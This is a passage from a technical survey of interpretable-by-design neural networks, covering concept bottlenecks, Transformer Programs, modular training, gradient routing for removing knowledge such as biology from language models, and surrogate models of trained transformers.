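Researchers label codes and senses after training, but in a concept-bottleneck model they choose at least some of the labels beforehand. The network scores each concept on a list, such as 0.9 for "legal language", and then predicts the next token from these scores. If the last step is linear, a concept's effect on a token's logit is the concept's score multiplied by a fixed weight. With a weight of 2 between "legal language" and "plaintiff", the concept would add 1.8 to the logit for "plaintiff", and a user could remove this effect by setting the concept's score to zero.

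The main difficulty is leakage, where the scores carry information that isn't in the concepts' names. No practical list of concepts covers everything that helps predict text, so training rewards the network for passing on the rest in some other way. Suppose any score above 0.5 means the text uses legal language. The network could output 0.91 when the next word is likely to be "plaintiff" and 0.94 when it's likely to be "defendant". Later layers could amplify the difference, but a user would see "legal language" both times.

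Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent the network from encoding extra information in the scores' fractional values, but it would also discard information about degree. The network could still use unusual combinations of concepts as a code. A designer can instead add a separate path for information that the named concepts don't capture. This reduces the incentive in training to encode that information in the scores, but the named concepts then explain only part of each prediction.

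One test for leakage is to replace the network's concept scores with the correct concept labels. If this makes the predictions worse, the model may have depended on something other than the concepts' stated meanings. The test isn't conclusive, because correct labels can also worsen predictions when the model has learned to compensate for ordinary errors in its scores.

Madsen and colleagues report that their concept-based language model loses little performance, but this doesn't rule out leakage, since leakage can keep performance high. Independent researchers would need to measure how much each prediction depends on the concepts' stated meanings and how much on anything else.

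### From programs to weights

Codes and concepts can label the information inside a network, but someone still has to work out how the network computes it. A program would describe both. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a small programming language for the operations that a transformer can carry out. It has three main types of operation:

- **Select** compares positions in a sequence and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as an attention head decides where to look.
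- **Aggregate** averages the values at the marked positions, like the output of an attention head.
- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, like an MLP layer.

To count how often each letter occurs in "abbc", a program can mark every pair of positions with the same letter and then count the marks in each row:

| | a | b | b | c | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
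| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. For example, it compiles one counting program into an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Researchers use these networks as test cases because their mechanisms are known, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the weights are interpretable because of the compiler, not training.

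### From training to programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, worked in the opposite direction. They restricted a transformer so that a script can convert it into Python after training:

1. The residual stream consists of named variables, each with its own coordinates. A variable with eight possible values takes up eight coordinates, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Every head or MLP layer reads particular variables and writes its result to new coordinates, so results never overlap.
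2. An attention head compares one variable at the current position with one variable at other positions. Each value of the first variable matches exactly one value of the second. The head copies a value from the nearest match, or from the start of the sequence if there is no match.
3. Some heads add up values instead of copying one, which lets the program count.
4. Each MLP layer is equivalent to a lookup table. With two input variables of eight values each, the table has 64 entries.

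The last step still uses ordinary real-valued weights to turn the variables into a score for each possible answer.

In their simplest example, the input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. If that letter occurred earlier, the program must output the number that followed it. For the input "a1b2a", the first attention head copies the previous token to each position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
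|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of the first head | start | a | 1 | b | 2 |

The second head uses a rule that appears in the Python code as

```
if token in {"a"}:
    return attn_1_output == "a"
```

The token at position 5 is "a", so the second head attends to position 2, where the first head's output is "a", and copies the token there, which is "1". If the last letter were new, the second head would attend to the start token instead, and the program would output "unknown". The trained program was right on every test example. It uses the same method as the pair of attention heads in ordinary language models that predicts "Obama" after "Barack" when the full name has appeared earlier in the text.

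### Correct tokens and correct answers

Friedman and colleagues trained programs on seven harder tasks, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and up to 8 for the others. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated these tasks and included two new ones on addition. They also measured how often the whole answer was right, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

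| Task | Tokens right, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens right, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Count values with the same frequency | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
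| Check brackets, two types | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Rank values by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% |
| Add two numbers | | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% |
| Add with hints about digit positions | | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% |

These results come from selected models, so a typical training run may do worse. The last ranking figure also comes from a model whose choices were not yet fully discrete, and it was measured on a test set with more ties.

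Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the tasks. Both got worse with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, but the programs declined more. Friedman and colleagues report an accuracy gap of over 50% in the hardest setting.

They also tried a real language task, finding the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The best program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a method that gives each word its most common label. The ordinary transformer was small and trained only for this task, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would compare with a large pretrained model.

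### Why training fails to find good programs

For many tasks, people can write a Transformer Program that is always correct, but training fails to find it. Friedman and colleagues therefore attribute most of the errors to optimization. Training also produces unnecessarily complicated programs. A RASP program can sort or reverse a sequence using two layers with one attention head each, while the best trained programs used three layers with eight heads each.

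Gradient descent can't adjust a choice between variables directly, so during training each head uses a weighted mixture of them. A setting called the temperature controls how even the mixture is. For example, if two variables have scores of 1 and 0, and we ignore the random noise that the method adds, their weights are 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3. At a temperature of 0.1, the first has more than 99.99% of the weight. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it until almost every mixture has nearly all its weight on one variable.

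Later parts of the network may learn to rely on mixtures that then disappear. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, one addition model gave the right answer 90.5% of the time partway through training, but the program extracted at that point got all the digits right only 14.2% of the time. Continuing to lower the temperature gave a final accuracy of 56.1%, so gradual training helped but didn't preserve the model's earlier accuracy.

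The result also depends on chance. On the task of counting values with the same frequency, five training runs each exceeded 99.89% accuracy while mixtures were still allowed, but only one ended with a perfect program, and the worst ended at 32%. Codebook models avoid this problem because they make predictions with discrete codes from the start, so only their gradients are approximate.

More data and larger models didn't reliably help. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of examples requested for the ranking task from 20,000 to 50,000, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.2%. Adding layers barely helped on the bracket task. Choosing better examples helped more often, although some of the improved models also had more attention heads or trained for longer.

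The restrictions also make programs grow with the size of the problem. Lee and colleagues' handwritten program for addition needs n + 2 layers for numbers with up to n digits. Their program for ranking by frequency uses a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of possible values. For N = 8 and V = 6, that is about 262,000 entries. Shorter solutions may exist, but a table like this would be impossibly large for a language model's vocabulary.

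### Is a long, exact program an explanation?

For simple tasks, reading the program can reveal mistakes that testing can miss. One counting program from Lee and colleagues answered every sampled test correctly but failed when the input was seven copies of the number 4. An automated search for counterexamples found this input. The code showed that the program counted the seven copies correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had 7 as its answer.

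After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs. Testing every input gives much stronger evidence than testing a sample, but it doesn't depend on readable code, since one could run an ordinary transformer on every input too. Tools that analyze the program's structure could in principle handle inputs that are too numerous to run, but one such tool took about 100 minutes to check another program on sequences of total length seven, and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours.

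The ranking programs are much harder to understand. Each has more than 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned attention and MLP components. Lee and colleagues traced one mistake on the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The program should list the values from most to least frequent, as 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. The scores for the second place were:

| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
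| Effect of correctly counting four 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count is correct, but it lowers the right answer's score more than the wrong answer's. This explains the mistake exactly, but not how the program ranks values in general. Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full algorithm. After they changed the training data and enlarged the model, the new program answered 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count had the wrong effect.

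A program can match a model exactly without explaining it. An ordinary transformer printed as a Python program, with its weights as constants, would be completely faithful but no easier to understand. Rudin claims that a model is interpretable if it has a completely faithful explanation, but the explanation should also let a person predict what the model will do on a new input without carrying out all of the model's calculations. The short program for letters and numbers meets this condition, but the ranking programs don't seem to.

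Friedman and colleagues suggest reading programs for complex tasks as collections of small functions rather than as single algorithms. In their program for finding names, one attention head copies a category from the previous word. If that category includes prepositions such as "at" and "In", the next word is more likely to be a place. A person can understand this function without reading the rest of the program. A sorting program of about 300 lines contains functions such as "look for a 1 if this position is early and a 4 if it is late". These are easy to read individually, but they don't amount to a general method for sorting.

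## Training networks to form separate modules

A long program is easier to understand if people can read one function at a time. Networks might also be easier to understand if they consisted of modules that researchers could study separately. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are modules of a kind, but an ordinary layer has no such divisions. Researchers have tried to create modules by penalizing certain connections or by choosing which part of the network learns from which data.

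### Structure and function

The word "module" has two meanings in this research. A structural module is a group of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of neurons that serves one function, such as processing French.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure structure with a number called clusterability. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix W into k modules and compute

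C = (sum of W_ij² where i and j are in the same module) / (sum of all W_ij²)

If no connections run between modules, C is 1. For k equal modules and random weights, it is about 1/k.

A network can have functional modules without structural ones. Suppose each of two layers has one neuron for French and one for English, with these weights between the layers:

| | French neuron, layer 2 | English neuron, layer 2 |
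|---|---|---|
| French neuron, layer 1 | 1 | −1 |
| English neuron, layer 1 | −1 | 1 |

French text sets the French neuron in layer 1 to 1 and the English one to 0. In layer 2, the French neuron then receives 1 and the English one receives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Deleting both English neurons would not change how the network responds to French. But half of the squared weight connects French neurons to English ones, so C is 0.5, the same as for random weights.

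Structural modules can also exist without functional ones. For example, an image classifier could have one group of neurons that receives only the left half of each picture and another that receives only the right half. The groups would have no connections to each other, and the last layer would add their scores. C would be 1 in every earlier layer, but recognising a dog that fills the picture would require both groups. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* likewise concludes that structural modularity is probably too simple a basis for defining specialization.

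### How modular ordinary networks are

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) examines how clusterable small image classifiers are. The researchers divided each network into four clusters and measured how much of the connection weight ran between them, then shuffled the weights and measured again. Pruned networks were often more clusterable than all 320 shuffled versions, but "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), by Filan and colleagues, reports that a training penalty made simple networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

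Golechha and colleagues also found little structure. When they split an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues looked for functional modules. To find a set of weights that could do one subtask, they froze a trained network and learned an on/off switch for every weight, with a penalty for each weight left on. Then they reversed all the switches. If the first set of weights serves only that subtask, the reversed network should fail at it but still do the others. As with circuit pruning, finding a set of weights that can do a subtask doesn't prove that the full network uses them in the same way.

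Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, sum up the research on ordinary networks as showing some modularity, but an imperfect kind.

### A penalty on long connections

One can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, without changing the network's output or the usual training penalties. So it makes no difference which neurons are neighbours. In a brain, a long connection takes up space, uses energy and delays signals. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why brains are more modular, and they imitate it in a method called brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position in space and add a penalty to the training loss:

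λ · Σ d · |w|

Here w is the weight of a connection and d is its length. In the experiments with formulas, the penalty on the longest connections was about 20 times the penalty on the shortest ones with the same weight.

Gradient descent changes weights gradually, so it can't easily move a neuron to a better position. Every 200 steps, the algorithm therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weights and tries swapping each with others in its layer. It makes the swap that reduces the penalty most. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so the network still computes the same function.

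Liu and colleagues first trained small networks on formulas with a known structure. One network had to compute two outputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)
y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

One network learned to compute outputs that have no inputs in common, and it split into two parts with no visible connections between them. Another network learned the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one of its layers, only one neuron remained active, and its activation closely tracked the sum under the square root.

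A third network added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 59. It formed three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module therefore probably supplies only part of the evidence for the answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each module could find the answer by itself, removing one would leave two correct votes. The network's connections also depend on its random starting weights. Changing these weights by about a millionth left the modules in mostly the same places but gave the later layers quite different connections.

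On a task about the 24 ways to reorder four objects, the network used nine active neurons to represent each reordering. Mathematicians can represent these reorderings with 3 × 3 matrices, which also have nine entries, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network discovered the same structure. However, they found that no linear transformation turns the matrices into the network's representation, so the matching number is weak evidence about how the network works. One neuron does have a clear meaning, since it is 1 for even reorderings and −1 for odd ones.

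A network trained to classify images of handwritten digits was less modular. It became sparse and stopped using pixels at the edges, which are always blank. The outputs for 1 and 7 moved next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. But Liu and colleagues don't report a separate module for each digit.

Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on the digits and stayed at 100% on the addition and reordering tasks. The error on the distance formula rose about elevenfold but was still small. All the experiments ran on an ordinary processor in two hours or less, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scales. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning and adds ways to find out what the modules do.

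### Training for clusterability

Golechha and colleagues decide in advance which neurons belong together. They divide a layer into four equal blocks and train the network to minimize

prediction loss − λC

Unlike the distance penalty, this method does not penalize connections within a block. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly without any connections between its blocks.

To test whether this made networks easier to analyze, the researchers used automated pruning to find a circuit for each of ten classes in an image classifier with 271,424 parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than circuits in the network trained for clusterability. Only 1,024 connections were possible between blocks, or 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing them can't explain most of the difference. The researchers compared circuit sizes only in small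 image classifiers, because the search takes too much computation in larger models.

The modules did not specialize more than blocks of an ordinary network. In the image classifier, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but blocks of the ordinary network also specialized in particular classes.

Golechha and colleagues then fine-tuned language models in the same way. In GPT-2, the modules became less interchangeable. For most examples, only one or two of the four could predict the right answer alone, whereas three or four blocks of an ordinary model often could. In a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters, they found that the modules hardly specialized in different kinds of chemistry question, and the modular version performed worse than the ordinary one. They conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", although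 the researchers may have looked for functions that were too broad or too narrow.

In July 2025, Golechha withdrew an earlier paper written with Cope and Schoots, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024).

### Choosing where a network learns something

A penalty on connections leaves each module's function unspecified. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) specify it through the training data. For example, they might let French text update only one group of neurons.

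They do this by replacing an activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The function stop(a) returns a but blocks gradients. The sum always equals a, so the network makes the same prediction, but the gradient that flows back through a is multiplied by m. If m is 1, the network learns as usual. If m is 0, this example can't change the earlier weights through that activation. Researchers can choose a different m for every neuron and every piece of text.

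In their first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and penalized large values in the code. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every example of 0–4. This separation doesn't happen by default, since a code trained only on one set of digits also works well for the other.

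They next trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients to all but one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6–18. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that coordinate, followed by related tokens such as "Oregon" and "Texas". Adding a number to this coordinate made the model write about California.

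Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the spread of a module's learning from labelled examples to related unlabelled text. What the module has learned also reduces the error on the unlabelled text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

### Removing knowledge from language models

If a capability is in a known place, researchers can delete it. Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added neurons to the model, routed selected tokens from that fifth to the new neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. Brief further training on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

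The usual alternative is to filter the unwanted stories out of the training data. Filtering was the most robust method when the researchers had labelled all of those stories. When some were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted ability, presumably because of absorption. A design that gave the labelled stories their own expert failed here because its other expert learned from the unlabelled ones. However, gradient routing made the model worse at predicting the remaining stories, and routing more text made its predictions worse still.

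The evidence from a larger model is harder to interpret. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the model generally. They then trained the model briefly on web text and two of the biology texts. Its loss remained 0.18 above the original on biology and 0.03 above on web text, so some of the effect was specific to biology. But much of the loss on any biology text comes from predicting ordinary English, so these numbers don't measure how much dangerous knowledge the model lost.

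### Imperfect labels and relearning

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and divide the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved parameters.
- Some of the text labelled as acceptable is processed with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
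- All other text trains the whole network as usual.

The method masks weight gradients instead of activation gradients. This prevents unwanted text from updating any weights except the reserved ones, whose gradients are unaffected.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was higher in smaller models, but they compared only models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

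Unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved parameters, as the absorption hypothesis predicts. But it also updated the other parameters nearly as much as English text did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data. The weaker filter removed the biology articles, and the stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking raised the loss on biology more than either filter did, and it preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter. The masked model needed 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary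 training to reach the same loss on general topics (the paper gives both figures).

To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which alters a model after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter biology only | 325 | 85 million |
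| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Filter biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |

The large gap between RMU and the other methods suggests that RMU mostly hides knowledge, while the others prevent most of the network from acquiring it. The masked model's small advantage over the weaker filter is less informative, because the masked model was also slightly worse in general and so had more to relearn.

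This result doesn't yet show that the method can remove knowledge of biological weapons from a frontier model. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because their models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities. Biology made up nearly 4% of their training text, probably more than the share of hazardous material in a real dataset. Even if the knowledge is removed, a user can supply it in the prompt. The method does have a practical advantage, because a single training run produces two models, one with the reserved parameters for trusted users and one without them for everyone else.

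### Knowing where a capability is but not how it works

With gradient routing, researchers know where a network stores its knowledge of biology because they chose the location. They still don't know what the 64 reserved neurons in each layer represent or how the model uses them to answer a question. Anyone reverse-engineering that knowledge has fewer neurons to examine, but those neurons are no easier to interpret, since they can be as polysemantic as any others.

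Cloud and colleagues reply that understanding the whole network is unnecessary. They argue that controlling a few critical properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception, might be enough to make significant safety guarantees. This is convincing for removal, since one can, without explaining any neurons, delete a module and measure how quickly the model relearns its contents. They also suggest auditing a model by checking when a module is strongly active, which could reveal that someone is using a restricted capability. This would work only if the rest of the network lacked that capability, which one could check by deleting the module.

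Absorption helps with removal but makes a module harder to label. The "California" coordinate also promoted other states, so an auditor who took its label literally would misread it. A biology module may also absorb harmless knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

Gradient routing also requires developers to choose a capability in advance and find examples of it. This is fairly easy for biology, but much harder for deception, where people may not recognise the examples. Reverse engineering, by contrast, could in principle uncover a mechanism that nobody had thought to look for.

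## Turning a trained dense network into an interpretable one

Gradient routing and most of the other designs have to be in place when training starts, so they cannot be applied to networks that are already trained. Developers have paid to train those networks, and a more interpretable network trained from scratch may work differently, so understanding it may reveal little about the one in use. Researchers have therefore tried to build more interpretable models, called surrogate models, that stand in for existing ones.

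### Three ways to stand in for a network

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik published an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. It uses the network to label examples, grows a tree that reproduces those labels, and measures how often the tree and the network agree.

Later methods differ in how much of the original they try to preserve:

- **Imitate the outputs.** The surrogate only has to make the same predictions, as the decision tree does. It can reach them in a completely different way.
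- **Imitate each layer.** Each part of the surrogate has a counterpart in the original and has to produce nearly the same vector from the same input.
- **Rewrite the weights exactly.** One can replace a matrix with a product of other matrices that equals it, so the network computes the same function on every possible input.

Rudin argues that an explanation must be wrong somewhere unless it equals the model. This objection applies to methods that train a new model to imitate a network's outputs or layers. Rewriting the network exactly in another form avoids the objection, but the new form may be no easier to read than the original.

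### Bridges between a sparse and a dense network

Gao and colleagues tried to use their weight-sparse transformers to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse network together with a set of bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder f, which maps the dense network's residual stream to the sparse network's, and a decoder g, which maps in the opposite direction.

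Let d and s be the dense and sparse streams at one of these points. Two of the training penalties make the translations accurate:

error(f(d), s) + error(g(s), d)

Here the error is the squared distance, normalized for scale. Two more penalties come from hybrid passes, which start in one network and finish in the other:

KL(p, S(f(d))) + KL(p, D(g(s)))

S and D are the remaining layers of the sparse and dense networks, and p is the dense network's own prediction. The first term is small if switching from the dense network to the sparse one partway through still gives the dense network's prediction. The second is small if switching from the sparse network to the dense one does. The training loss is the sum of these penalties over all the bridges plus the sparse network's ordinary prediction loss.

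Ideally, any mixture of layers from the sparse and dense networks would work. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues train only on the mixtures that switch from one network to the other once.

They then tested whether changing one readable channel in the sparse network has the expected effect in the dense one. Suppose a channel is 2 inside a double-quoted string and −2 inside a single-quoted one. To change "double" to "single", they multiply the difference, −4, by the vector that the bridge assigns to this channel, correct for the networks' different scales, and add the result to the dense network's activations. They can also apply only a fraction of the change.

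In the first test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote, and the channel distinguished single from double quotes. Steering the channel towards "single" steeply increased the dense network's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

The second test relied on a difference in Python syntax: "while True" is followed by a colon, and "return True" by a new line. One channel was strongly negative throughout lines that began with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense network code ending in "return True" and steered this channel towards its value for "while True". The colon became more likely, but its probability rose less steeply than that of the single quote had. They interpret this as a partial edit of what the network represents about the line.

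These results cover two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense network, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. The tests are still informative because training only requires the dense network to work with translations of ordinary activations. It doesn't guarantee that a deliberate change will have the right effect. But the tests show at most that both networks represent the type of quote. The dense network could compute the quote type differently from the sparse one, and a direction found without any sparse network might steer the dense network equally well.

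### Splitting matrices into sparse factors

Training a second network is expensive. Yan and colleagues instead approximate each weight matrix W of the original by a product AB, where A and B contain many zeros. For an input x, written as a row, the layer then computes

xW ≈ xAB = Σ zᵢBᵢ, with zᵢ = x · Aᵢ

The algorithm approximates a weight matrix W with a product AB. It fixes the total number of nonzero entries in A and B and alternates between improving A and improving B to minimize the average of ‖xW − xAB‖² over activations x from a sample of text. Each unit i multiplies the input x by column i of A to get a number zᵢ, then adds zᵢ times row i of B to the output. Because the output is a sum over units, researchers can ablate one unit without changing the others' contributions.

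The method replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small with a version that had half as many nonzero weights, and it needed only 16,384 tokens to bring the increase in loss down to 0.0009. Transcoders, which learn sparse features to imitate the same computation, needed about 2 million tokens to reach a similar loss. The method also worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, but replacing a single matrix in a model that large is a mild test.

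The circuits had fewer connections than those of the transcoders. On a task in which the answer must exceed a number in the prompt, a version with a quarter of the original number of nonzero weights needed 12,303 connections to preserve full performance, while a transcoder needed 184,320. This 15-fold difference is partly because each transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, whereas the factors average 768 per unit. The transcoder's circuit therefore contains 48 features, and the factors' circuit would contain about 16 units of average size. The sparser version also raised the loss by 0.008, considerably more than the transcoder did.

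These circuits lie within a single matrix, while the rest of GPT-2 runs as usual. Their units also have far more connections than the neurons in Gao and colleagues' sparse networks, which have only a few each. When Yan and colleagues replaced both matrices of an MLP layer, results were more mixed, and the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons.

They also tested exact factorizations. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts without approximation, but each part uses every input and affects every output. These parts needed more connections than the sparse factors to reach the same performance, as did exact factors built from random matrices. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the sparse connections rather than the factorization itself.

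Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small is harder because the errors accumulate:

| Network, each with 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors of GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| The same factors after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

The converted network reached the same loss as the sparse network trained from scratch with less than 1% as much training text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2. On two of four tasks, the circuits in the two networks were broadly similar in size. On the other two, ablating the circuits hurt the converted network's performance but did little or no damage to that of the network trained from scratch.

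However, the fine-tuning weakens the connection to GPT-2, because it trains the factors to predict text with no penalty for departing from GPT-2's predictions. A loss of 3.44 shows that the result is a decent language model, but not that it has kept GPT-2's mechanisms.

### Experts that share a dense layer

Transcoders lose accuracy because they build every output from a few fixed vectors. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replace these vectors with whole matrices. Their Mixture of Decoders keeps a dense hidden layer z of the original width and sends it through a few of many experts:

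y = Σ aₙ(Wₙz)

A gate computes the weights aₙ from the layer's input and sets all but K of them to zero. Storing tens of thousands of separate matrices would take too much memory, so all the experts share one matrix D, and each has its own vector cₙ that rescales the result. The layer therefore simplifies to

y = (Σ aₙcₙ) ⊙ (Dz)

If Dz is (2, 4, 6) and the only active expert has weight 1 and vector cₙ = (1, 0.5, 2), the output is (2, 2, 12). As long as cₙ contains no zeros, the expert's matrix has the same rank as D, so even one active expert can produce as wide a range of outputs as the original layer.

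Oldfield and colleagues trained such layers on 480 million tokens to imitate MLP layers in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every sparsity level, the new layers raised the models' loss less when inserted than transcoders with about as many parameters did, and they imitated the MLP layers with up to ten times less error. In GPT-2 Small, a new layer has 37.7 million parameters, eight times as many as the MLP layer it replaces. The gate also adds computation whenever the model runs.

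The researchers checked the experts with probes and steering rather than by measuring circuits. Single experts detected topics such as news categories about as well as transcoder features did. Two language models rated text produced by steering with 100 of the experts about as highly for coherence and a common theme as text produced by steering with transcoder features.

The design is therefore more faithful but not clearly more interpretable. It also leaves more to explain, because an expert's output depends on thousands of dense neurons in z, whereas a transcoder feature always writes the same vector. Knowing that the "sports" expert is active doesn't reveal what those neurons contribute.

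### Sparser attention

All of the methods above leave attention patterns dense or nearly dense. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a finished transformer so that its heads attend to fewer tokens while the model keeps its original pretraining loss. Barez and colleagues describe a related method, SPARTAN, which penalizes the number of attention links but requires the loss to match a dense counterpart's. They report that the resulting heads attend only to specific tokens, with performance close to the original.

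Making a trained network's attention sparse should make its circuits faster to trace, since a researcher can ignore every token that a head doesn't read. It doesn't explain what the MLP layers do with the information, and it is unknown whether encouraging sparse attention from the start of training would produce simpler circuits.

Like removing LayerNorm, this procedure produces a modified model. If developers deploy the modified model, an explanation of it describes the system in use, and differences from the original matter only if they make the model worse. But if the original stays in use, matching its average loss isn't enough to show that the explanation applies to it, because the two models can make different predictions on individual inputs.

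### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A surrogate can match the original network on familiar data and diverge from it elsewhere. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen et al., 2023) showed this with small transformers trained on controlled datasets.

The first task was to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The trained networks were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on sequences with deeper nesting. The researchers then simplified the attention in the second and last layer in three ways:

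- They kept only the few directions that account for most of the variation in its queries and keys.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the head put all its attention on the single highest-scoring token.

With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. The two often disagreed on new arrangements, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Clustering had the same problem, so someone who studied either simplification would have underestimated how well the original network generalizes. Someone who studied the version that put all the attention on one token would have overestimated it, because that version was faithful except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original.

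The simplified queries and keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. This coarse information may be enough to find the right bracket in easy cases, but not when several open brackets have odd depths.

In the second task, four-layer networks learned to predict the next character of Java functions. Simplifying a head changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. This gap was largest for names that had already occurred in the function. With one head simplified, predictions on these names agreed with the original network's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in the other languages. This head appeared to continue repeated patterns, like the pair of heads that completes "Barack Obama". Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference to how many predictions changed.

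Friedman and colleagues studied only small networks, simplified one component at a time, and did not test bridges or sparse factors. But any method that fits a surrogate to a sample of data could have the same problem. Suppose one neuron detects Python code, another detects indented text, and all the indented text in the sample is Python. A surrogate can use a single unit for both without error on the sample, but then treat an indented poem as code.

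### When a surrogate explains the original

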